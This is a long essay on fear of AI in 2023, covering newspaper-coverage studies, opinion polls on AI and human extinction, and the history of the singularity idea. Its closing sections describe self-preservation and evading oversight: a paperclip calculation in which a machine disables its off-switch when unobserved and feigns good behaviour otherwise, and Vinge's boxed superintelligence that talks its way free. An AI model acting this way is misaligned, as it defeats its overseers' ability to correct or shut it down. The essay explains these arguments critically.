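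The 61% rise for the regional group probably exaggerates the change at individual papers. The index rose by 16% at the Manchester Evening News, 19% at the Münchner Merkur, 50% at the San Francisco Chronicle and 59% at La Voz de Galicia. (The fifth paper, Ouest France, ran very few AI headlines.) A group average can rise faster than the figures for its members if each paper's share of the headlines changes. The published totals imply that La Voz de Galicia, which had the least anxious headlines of the ten papers, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT and about a third afterwards.

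### Did national newspapers spread panic?

Sanguinetti and Palomo found that wording became less alarming as the story grew at four of the five national newspapers, which is evidence against the idea that these papers whipped up a panic. The exception was El País, where their index of alarming wording rose by 12.94%. In both groups the index began to decline in March, when GPT-4 and the pause letter came out.

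This is decent evidence against the claim in its simple form. But the national papers started higher, and the regional ones overtook them only in February. The Guardian and the New York Times still had the second and third highest scores for the whole year. National papers also ran 5.42 times as many AI headlines as before, so a regular reader would have seen far more anxious ones, even though the typical headline had become slightly calmer. The study ended on 31 May, a day after the extinction statement, so it missed nearly all the coverage of that spring's most alarming warning.

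Words about danger became more common after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) examines "frames", the situations that words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" call to mind. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it, and the frame for warnings became up to three times as common. Many of the later articles referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were.

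### How much of the coverage was about extinction?

Two Spanish studies looked more closely at which dangers were reported. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles about AI that six Spanish news outlets published between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched for the word "risk" (*riesgo*) and found 547 statements that specified who or what was in danger. Of these statements, 27.7% concerned civilisation and humanity, 26.5% individuals, 17.9% the economy, 10.4% social groups, 8.6% institutions and 8.0% technical systems. Only five statements concerned the environment.

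The leading category is broader than extinction. It includes superintelligent systems that escape control, but also autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns that could destabilise whole societies. (The counts need some caution too. For one newspaper, the published table lists 111 passages with the word "risk" but 282 passages with that word in connection with AI, which cannot both be right.)

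Statements about civilisation and humanity were most frequent in April (25), May (31) and November (42), when the British government held its AI Safety Summit. García-Orosa and colleagues connect the May figure with the extinction statement, but that appeared on 30 May, too late to explain much of the month's total. Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's Senate testimony, both earlier in the month, are likelier causes.

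Journalists and their newspapers made up 28.6% of the voices in these debates about risk, governments and regulators 25.6%, companies 21.5% and academics 15.9%. Members of the public made up only 4.6%, and charities and campaign groups 3.8%. Readers therefore heard about the danger mostly from people with a professional stake in the subject.

In *El tecnopesimismo en la prensa escrita española en el debate público*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) examined 912 articles published in twelve Spanish newspapers from 23 April to 23 May 2023. They used AI software to help pick out 344 passages on ethical questions. The most common topics were the destruction of humanity and the need for ethical standards, at 11.5% each. The destruction of humanity was the topic of 25.7% of passages from technology companies, compared with 10.1% of those from journalists and 6.4% of those from experts and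 scientists. The gap is wide, though the company figure is imprecise because it rests on fewer than 20 passages. Journalists in the sample focused more on malicious uses such as fraud and disinformation.

Extinction was less prominent in the broadest count of English-language coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported some negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these articles, while 50.6% mentioned risks to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights. Existential risks were somewhat more common in European outlets (9.0%) than in the sample as a whole, and in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than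 in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

These percentages differ so much mainly because the researchers used different denominators. The last column of the table shows percentages of all the AI articles in each collection. For the Spanish studies, I assumed that every relevant passage came from a different article, which gives the highest possible figure for the passages found.

| Study | Period | Published share on threats to humanity | Share of all AI articles collected |
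|---|---|---|---|
| García-Orosa and colleagues | December 2022 to November 2023 | 27.7% of statements naming a risk | at most 5.6% |
| González-Arias and López-García | 23 April to 23 May 2023 | 11.5% of passages on ethics | at most 4.3% |
| Allaham and colleagues | January 2022 to October 2024 | 7.24% of articles with a negative effect | about 2.8% |

All three methods miss some articles. A Spanish journalist could write about the end of humanity without using the word "risk" or raising a question of ethics. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, and they found that GPT-4o put roughly one effect in seven into a plainly wrong category. Their average covers 34 months, so the share in spring 2023 could have been much higher. Still, the errors would have to be very large for extinction to have been the main subject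 of AI news. It was prominent within the discussion of risk, but most articles about AI were about something else.

A second paper by the same team, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), shows that a broader label could easily inflate the figure. Of the American articles that reported harm from AI, 20.0% fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category includes both the end of humanity and chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Right-leaning outlets tended to write about the end of humanity and left-leaning outlets about weak safeguards, so the same percentage could represent quite different fears.

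### Headlines and their readers

A reviewer of Sanguinetti and Palomo's article asked why looking at headlines was enough. They replied that a headline is a partial and sometimes misleading piece of a story, which makes it a good place to look for distortion. That is a sound reason to use headlines to study how newspapers present AI, but headlines reveal little about what people took away from the coverage. The other reviewer wondered whether the anxiety was the journalists' own or a way to attract clicks. Counting words cannot settle that question either.

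Sanguinetti and Palomo acknowledge that they had no audience data and suggest that later studies include social media reactions to each story. Those reactions would show which stories people shared, but not whether they were afraid. The press and its readers can also differ in mood. The first Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, which Sanguinetti and Palomo cite, found that 42% of digital news coverage was optimistic about AI and 13% was pessimistic. On social media, 23% of opinions were optimistic and 31% were pessimistic.

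## How many people were afraid in 2023, and of what?

The number of people who were afraid of AI in 2023 depends on how strong a feeling counts as fear. In the main American polls that year that asked about AI as a threat to humanity, between 43% and 63% of people were worried or agreed that it might be one. Far fewer worried about AI in their daily lives, and fewer still expected it to cause human extinction within ten years.

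### The polls side by side

The pollsters found their respondents in different ways. Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 American adults in the last week of January, most of them at randomly dialled numbers. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports an online survey of 11,201 people recruited from randomly chosen home addresses. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. It asked Americans about human extinction twice in April, and *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the result of a third poll in November. A separate series by YouGov (2023) covers Britain.

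The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of these pollsters, only Morning Consult asked about the singularity by name, in its online survey *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023). The market research company Ipsos polled for the news agency Reuters, and Daily Maverick ran the Reuters story as *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023). The sample size and fuller wording come from AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated until January 2024.

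| Date in 2023 | Pollster and sample | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 January | Monmouth University, 805 US adults | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence? | 55% very or somewhat worried (44% in 2015) |
| 3 April | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
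| 3–6 April | Morning Consult, 2,203 US adults | How much have you heard about the AI singularity? | 41% a lot or some |
| 3–6 April | Morning Consult, same sample | How concerned are you about AI posing an existential threat? | 63% very or somewhat concerned |
| 7–11 April | YouGov, 1,000 US citizens | Much the same as on 3 April, after different questions | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Mid-April | Rethink Priorities, 2,444 US adults | How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? | 28% a fair amount or more |
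| Mid-May | Ipsos for Reuters, 4,415 US adults | Could AI's uncontrollable effects put humankind's future at risk? | 61% agreed |
| About May | YouGov, British adults | Which are the likeliest causes of human extinction? (up to three) | 17% chose robots or AI (7% in February 2022) |
| 31 July–6 August | Pew Research Center, 11,201 US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned (38% in December 2022) |
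| 20 November | YouGov, 1,989 US adults | Same as on 3 April | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

Wording probably explains part of the difference between the polls. Monmouth, Morning Consult and Ipsos asked whether AI *could* endanger humanity or might pose a threat, and got 55% to 63%. YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race and got 43% to 46%. Just before asking, Morning Consult also told its respondents that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak wanted a pause in AI development. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to raise the figure. According to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future*, 22% disagreed with the statement and 17% were not sure.

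### Was Monmouth's increase real?

Monmouth University had asked the same question in the spring of 2015 for *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The share of worried people was 11 points higher in 2023. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for the 2023 poll. The simple formula gives only 3.5 points for 805 people, but Monmouth's figure also allows for weighting, which makes a sample less precise.

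Monmouth's 2015 margin is 3.1 points without that allowance. The margin for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(5.7² + 3.1²), or about 6.5 points. If the 2015 margin needs the same enlargement as the 2023 one, it becomes 5.1 points, and the margin for the difference is still less than 8. The 11-point rise is therefore too large to be sampling error alone.

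Most of the change was at the two ends of the scale. The share of people who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%. The answers in between hardly moved. (Monmouth reached most people by landline in 2015 and by mobile phone in 2023, which may have affected the result in ways that no margin of error covers.)

The same respondents were about as pessimistic about AI's everyday effects as those polled in 2015. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who expected them to harm people's quality of life went from 54% to 56%. So the fear of a threat to human existence grew without a general turn against AI.

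### When did the fear rise?

Monmouth's poll ended on 30 January 2023, before the Bing transcript, GPT-4 and the pause letter, so none of these can explain its result. ChatGPT might explain it, since it had been out for two months and 60% of respondents had heard of such products. But the two polls were nearly eight years apart, so worry could have risen at any point between them. ChatGPT's publicity is also a less convincing explanation because Monmouth found about as much worry among people who had heard little or nothing about recent AI developments as among those who had heard a lot.

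Pew's surveys show more clearly when concern rose. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then 52% in August 2023. Nearly all of the rise came in the eight months that included that spring's warnings. Growing awareness alone can't explain it, because the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by only 7 points, to 33%, and concern rose within groups too, by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and 19 points among those who had heard a little. But the question did not mention any threat to humanity, so respondents may well have been thinking of privacy or work.

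American worry about extinction seems to have stopped growing by early April. YouGov found that 46% were worried then and 43% in November, after Hinton's departure from Google, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement. The simple sampling margin for that difference is about 2.3 points, so worry may have fallen slightly and almost certainly did not rise. The unconcerned share rose from 40% to 47%, partly because fewer people were undecided.

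Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry on 3 June, four days after the extinction statement. According to AI Impacts, 32% worried a fair amount or more, compared with 28% or 29% in April, depending on the rounding. That is a small change after such a prominent warning. The pause letter could have had a larger effect, but it made the news just before YouGov's first poll, and YouGov has no earlier American figure for comparison.

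### The British series

Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were chosen by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause was chosen by a larger share in 2023 than in February 2022. ChatGPT was released and most of the public warnings were made in the 15 months between those two polls, so the polls cannot separate the effects of the release and the warnings.

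The share of Britons expecting an event that would wipe out humanity within their lifetime stayed at around one in ten, but Britons named AI as a possible cause more often. They still named it far less often than nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

Answers to another YouGov question suggest that unease was growing before ChatGPT. In 2016, about 27% of Britons thought the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. The figure rose to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, so almost half of the increase came before the chatbot was released. By then, as many people wanted plans for AI as for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis.

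### Optimism since 1987

Monmouth asked whether AI would do society more good than harm if scientists managed to develop it, a question borrowed from a 1987 survey by the polling company Cambridge Reports.

| Expected effect of AI on society | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| About equal good and harm | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
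| No answer or don't know | 12% | 4% | 3% |

The public was less optimistic than a generation earlier. Monmouth concluded that it was more pessimistic, but the share expecting more harm than good was practically the same in all three years, while the share giving the middle answer grew. Most of the decline in optimism came before 2015 and so was not caused by chatbots.

Monmouth's 9% is better evidence of how opinion changed over time than of how many Americans expected more good than harm from AI. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good than harm and 31% more harm than good. It suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as computers "able to think for themselves" had led people to imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities also let people choose from more degrees of good and harm, and its respondents, who were paid to take online studies, may have been unusually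 comfortable with technology. The difference of 39 points between two polls less than three months apart suggests that many people had no settled opinion.

### Why did 46% survive a change of question?

Critics of YouGov's 3 April poll objected to the questions that came before the one on extinction. The first was whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The second was about a pause in AI development and quoted the pause letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents who had just read those words might have felt obliged to be concerned. YouGov made four main changes for its second poll a few days later.

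1. It began by asking how likely the human race was to end within various periods, and how concerned people were about this, without naming a cause.
2. It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and moved the one about a pause to a later place.
3. It presented AI as one of nine possible causes of extinction.
4. It first asked how likely AI was to end the human race. The 10% who called this impossible did not have to say how concerned they were, and YouGov counted them as part of the total.

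The result was again 46%, which suggests that the earlier questions had made little difference and that people already had some opinion about AI and extinction. The second poll had a margin of error of about 3 points, so the changes could still have had a small effect in either direction.

The new version may also have removed one source of bias and added another. Before YouGov named any causes, 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race, but once it did, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons also fears extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than the general event that contains it. Mentioning a threat therefore raises concern about it. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned even about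 an alien invasion ending humanity.

The 46% therefore doesn't depend much on the order of the questions, but it includes people who may never have thought about AI and extinction until YouGov asked.

### How deep was the fear?

AI ranked fifth of the nine threats in YouGov's poll. Nuclear weapons and world war each concerned 66% of respondents, pandemics 53% and climate change 52%. AI was just ahead of an act of God (42%) and an asteroid impact (37%). When people judged how likely each threat was to end humanity, AI fell to seventh.

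Other pollsters also found AI low on the list of public worries. AI Impacts reports that 56% of registered voters in a Fox News poll in May were extremely or very concerned about AI, but it ranked only 13th of 16 issues. In a March poll by the research company Public First, AI ranked sixth of seven dangers by how much people worried about them. It ranked last as a possible cause of a breakdown of civilisation, a risk that 28% thought was real.

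Rethink Priorities objected that people might call themselves "concerned" because extinction seems probable, because it would be terrible, or because the thought causes anxiety. It therefore asked about likelihood and daily worry separately. It found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI's negative effects, while 72% worried only a little or not at all. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

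People might have played down their fears to avoid seeming foolish. To check this, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess how many other Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both higher than the 9% who said they believed this themselves. Some people may have been too embarrassed to state their own belief, or they may have guessed badly, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

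Estimates of exact probabilities varied even more between polls. In Public First's poll, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would wipe out humanity within a hundred years was 1%. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 15%. Public First offered six options, of which 1% was the third lowest, and people without a firm opinion often choose something near the middle of a list. Neither figure can be taken as the public's estimate.

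Few pollsters used the word "afraid". In July, 55% of voters agreed with the statement "I feel afraid of artificial intelligence" in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI. When Fox News asked people in May to give their reactions to AI in their own words, 16% gave answers such as "afraid", "scared" or "dangerous". The 16% figure is probably closer to the share of people for whom fear was the main response, because nobody had suggested the word.

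Elsewhere, too, only a minority thought harm from AI was likely. According to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023), Ipsos surveyed 24,471 adults in 34 countries for its predictions for 2023. An average of 27% per country thought it likely that a rogue AI program would cause problems around the world, a much milder event than extinction.

### Why were AI users more worried?

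People who used AI were more likely to fear it than people who did not. In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so the users were not simply more anxious about everything. Morning Consult found a smaller gap, with 70% of weekly users and 60% of non-users concerned about the existential threat from AI.

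Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* suggests that regular users were more concerned than non-users because they may have seen a chatbot invent facts or claim to be human. Its figures support a simpler explanation, which is that regular users were more likely to have an opinion. Only 5% of weekly users had none, against 17% of non-users. Among people with an opinion, nearly equal shares were concerned, at 74% of weekly users and 72% of non-users.

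This can't explain the larger gap between users and non-users in YouGov's poll, because only about 7% of its sample was undecided. Age might explain some of it. In Morning Consult's poll, about half of those aged 18 to 34 had used AI in the past month, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov found that young people were much more worried about extinction than old people, so its users may have been more worried partly because they were younger. In Morning Consult's poll, worry hardly varied with age, and the gap between users and non-users was small.

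### Were the old or the young more worried?

Monmouth and YouGov appear to contradict each other about age. In Monmouth's figures, worry about AI's threat to human existence rises with age, from 46% at ages 18 to 34 to 55% at 35 to 54 and 61% at 55 and over. Monmouth's report says that this worry "decreases with age", which is almost certainly a mistake in the text. Weighted by each age group's share of the sample, the figures average 54.8%, which matches the published total of 55%. Swapping the figures for the youngest and oldest groups would give an average of about 53%. Worry also rose with age in 2015, though less steeply, from 42% to 43% and 49%.

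In YouGov's second April poll, by contrast, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. This 30-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the sampling margin for the difference would be about 11 points even with just 150 people in each group. Monmouth's 15-point gap is less certain, because the margin for groups of that size is about 14 points after weighting.

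Younger respondents to YouGov's poll were more worried than older ones about extinction in general. Before the poll mentioned any cause, 62% of those under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. The age gaps for climate change, asteroids and alien invasion were about as large as the one for AI. Rethink Priorities also found that older people were less likely to expect AI to cause extinction.

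Older people were more uneasy than younger people when asked about AI in daily life. Pew found that 61% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 29. Both patterns would make sense if older Americans liked AI less while younger ones could more easily imagine the end of the world. Monmouth's respondents may have taken its question to be mainly about distrust of thinking machines. The polling method could also matter, because older people who volunteer for online panels may be more comfortable with technology than those who answer a telephone poll. None of the pollsters tested these explanations.

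Politics made no consistent difference. In the Ipsos poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In Morning Consult's poll, the figures for concern about an existential threat were 65% and 64%.

### What were people afraid of?

Few people feared the singularity by name. In Morning Consult's poll, 12% had heard a lot about it, 29% had heard some and 32% had heard nothing, yet 58% were concerned that AI would achieve it. Many of them must have been reacting to the questionnaire's definition, "the point at which artificial general intelligence exceeds human intelligence", which is much narrower than the usual one.

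Morning Consult found similar levels of concern about several possible developments in AI. In its survey, 59% of respondents were concerned about AI reaching AGI, 56% about AI becoming able to feel, and 63% about AI thinking and acting without human input. The same share, 63%, were concerned about AI posing an existential threat, although that would be far worse than the others. The similar figures suggest a general unease about AI rather than several separate fears.

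When pollsters described a loss of control over AI, most people found it plausible. In the Ipsos poll, 67% agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. In an August Morning Consult poll for Axios, 65% said there was definitely or probably a threshold after which humans could not take back control of AI.

Without prompting, people thought of more ordinary problems. YouGov found that when Britons thought about AI, 52% first thought of everyday matters such as its effect on jobs and society, while 17% first thought of apocalypse. In a YouGov poll in the United States in August, 85% were concerned about misleading fake video and audio, the most common concern. Pew found that 53% of Americans thought AI did more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private.

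Rethink Priorities examined which beliefs predicted daily worry about AI. The expectation that AI would do more harm than good was the strongest predictor, ahead of the belief that it would cause extinction within fifty years. The belief that AI would become more intelligent than people was the weakest of the three. About two-thirds of Americans thought this at least moderately likely, but only 28% of the public worried about AI even a fair amount, so most of that two-thirds can't have been worrying about it much.

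## Where did the idea of the singularity come from?

Few Americans knew the singularity by name in 2023, but its central idea was about 160 years old. A Victorian satirist had suggested that machines improve faster than people and will therefore end up in charge. Later writers worked out how and when this might happen, and for a long time many of them looked forward to it.

### Butler and Turing

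Samuel Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, which published it on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. He suggested that usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection among machines. He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than any animal had evolved, and so "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

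Butler expected people to end up like horses and dogs, well fed and kindly treated, since the machines would still need people to repair and reproduce them. He still recommended "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, it would prove they were already slaves. Butler was joking, but he made the serious point that people can become unable to give up a technology long before it is cleverer than they are.

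Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, an Erewhonian scholar explains why. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, because he expects no comparable advance in human abilities. He therefore wants to destroy the most advanced existing machines while people still can, even though he admits they are harmless. He also doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense. In his 1863 letter, by contrast, Butler had described future machines as free of greed and jealousy, and better than people at self-control.

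It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, although he denied that he was making fun of Darwin. His argument also lacks the main element of an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that machines already helped to make other machines, but human inventors improved them.

The mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, mentioned *Erewhon* in a lecture of about 1951. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip people. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC talk in May 1951, he considered keeping them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked. His only estimate of when the danger might come was "within the next millennium".

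Historians disagree about how serious Turing was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called such passages "comic-strip stuff", while others read them as satire on intellectuals who feared for their own position. Turing's reasons were specific to computers, whereas Butler had relied on an analogy with animals.

### Von Neumann and Good

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero from above, and has no value at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word into the discussion of technology in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could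 not continue in their familiar form.

Many histories of the singularity begin with this remark, but it is a slender foundation. It is a single sentence about an undated conversation, published after von Neumann's death, and Ulam does not make clear which of them used the word. He does not mention intelligent machines either. In the sentence before, von Neumann worries that people might lose interest in science. (Ulam also recalls that von Neumann thought a calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and was wrong.)

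I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, supplied the missing mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on what the machines did. He thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Six years later, in his better-known paper on the intelligence explosion, he wrote that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

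Good was hopeful in 1965, when he wrote that humanity's survival depended on such a machine. He expected people to fear and respect these machines, and perhaps even love them. But his assistant Leslie Pendleton told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In autobiographical notes from 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He had come to believe that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

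### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, introduced the term "singularity" in its present sense in a 1983 magazine article. He gave a fuller account in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge considered intelligence beyond the human level the essence of the singularity, and thought that accelerating technology without it would only bring a glut of riches. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought writers of realistic science fiction had noticed it first, because they kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine what came next.

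Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are awake and more intelligent than people
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

He thought it would probably be much easier to improve human intelligence than to build a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped that this would also be safer, but was no longer sure. Enhanced individuals could become a sinister elite, he thought, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than people, who inherit a deadly attitude to competition from millions of years of evolution.

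Vinge's paper contains early forms of several arguments that became common in 2023. He thought a ban would fail even if every government were terrified of the singularity, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that gave it up would only let another get it first. He also didn't think people could lock up a superhuman machine and use its answers safely. He asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. One day for the jailers would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that would happen to set the prisoner free. He thought building strict rules into the machine would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer more dangerous versions.

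This thought experiment concerns only speed. Vinge distinguished a fast human-like mind, which he called weakly superhuman, from a strongly superhuman mind, which differs in kind. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, which would undermine the ordinary idea of a self.

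Vinge's singularity was frightening mainly because nobody could know what would come after it. He accepted that humanity might become extinct, but he did not predict it. He also imagined people becoming immortal or being treated kindly by their successors, and ended by doubting that the usual ideas of good and evil would fit such a world.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much more cheerful about the same prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, which would inherit the future. People might join them by transferring their minds into machines, now usually called uploading. Moravec hoped for the successors Butler had joked about, but he did not claim that biological humans would stay in charge.

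Ray Kurzweil popularized the hope. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge in conversation that it is human. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept that date for human-level AI and put the singularity in 2045. He calculated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book.

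Kurzweil predicted that tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect human brains to computers and help to end disease and ageing. Vinge had thought that life after the singularity could not be predicted, but Kurzweil described it in detail. He also discussed dangers, including engineered viruses and hostile AI, and expected people to manage them.

The hope depends heavily on people merging with machines before an independent superintelligence appears, and Kurzweil's account of the merger doesn't show that they will. If they do, there may be no separate superintelligence to control. Otherwise, the superintelligence will already have its own goals by the time people can improve their brains, and Good's problem of keeping it under control remains.

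### How did the promise become a threat?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about the singularity. As a teenager in 1996 he predicted it would happen by 2021, and in 2000 he cofounded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring about superhuman AI. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. In the following years he decided this was a serious mistake. By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's stated aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

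Two arguments were mainly responsible for this change. One, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Making a route planner better at finding fast routes, for example, does not make it better at judging where the driver ought to go. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already warned that a machine might pursue a goal its makers had stated badly. The orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence would not by itself correct the error.

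The other argument, instrumental convergence, is that an AI would tend to seek control over resources whatever its final goal. Geoffrey Hinton used it in 2023, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had set out a version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a machine with almost any goal also has reason to keep running and to prevent people from changing that goal.

A small calculation shows why this does not require a fear of death. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it will make 1,000 if it keeps running. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it makes any. Disabling the switch would take enough time to reduce its output by 10 paperclips.

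| Choice | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 |
| Disable the switch, with no chance of discovery | 990 |
| Try to disable it, with a 50% chance that operators notice and shut the machine down | 0.5 × 990 = 495 |

If the machine can disable the switch safely, it does better by doing so, and the same would be true if it were making medicines. If it would probably be caught, it does better to behave. Bostrom called this danger a treacherous turn. A machine with bad goals might cooperate while it was weak and stop once it could win, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good goals.

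Neither argument is enough on its own to predict disaster. Orthogonality means we can't assume that an intelligent machine would have good goals, and instrumental convergence explains why a machine with the wrong goal might come into conflict with people. To explain why people would lose, the case also needs an intelligence explosion or some other source of great power. Bostrom combined these arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked in a chapter title whether doom was the default outcome. The book brought the case to a much larger audience. He mostly avoided the word "singularity", which he thought had acquired too many "technoutopian connotations".

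Critics can accept the orthogonality thesis and still doubt the conclusion, because a possible outcome may not be likely. Developers train an AI on human writing and reward it for behaviour that people approve of, which might make its goals roughly human rather than a random pick from all conceivable ones. Yudkowsky answers that roughly human goals may not be good enough for a system with enormous power, and that training rewards the appearance of good behaviour. Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reject the thesis because they think that reason alone can show a mind how it ought to act. This would help only if the AI reasoned in the relevant way and acted on its conclusions.

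Instrumental convergence also depends on the kind of goal a machine has. A machine whose goal is to make exactly ten paperclips seems to need few resources. Bostrom replied that it could never be completely certain it had made ten, and might use ever more resources to check. That reply works for a machine that pursues even the tiniest gain in probability, whatever resources that takes, but less well for one that stops when a result is good enough. The arguments therefore give good reason to worry about powerful machines that maximise something, but are weaker evidence about how an AI trained in some other way will behave.

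### The philosophers' version

Most of this discussion took place outside universities, in popular books, internet forums and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Chalmers joined it after being invited to speak at the institute's 2009 Singularity Summit. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off. His 2010 paper broke the case for superintelligence into three premises that critics could challenge individually: people will build human-level AI, this will lead to AI beyond the human level, and that will lead to AI far beyond it.

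One of his arguments for human-level AI does not rely on computers getting steadily faster.

1. The human brain is a machine, a system whose parts follow physical laws.
2. People will eventually be able to imitate that machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.
3. An imitation of this kind would be a human-level AI.

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computation could imitate the brain. Chalmers answers that the AI need not be an ordinary computer, because if the brain depends on unusual quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. The philosopher John Searle objects that an imitation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone, because a machine that acted like a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

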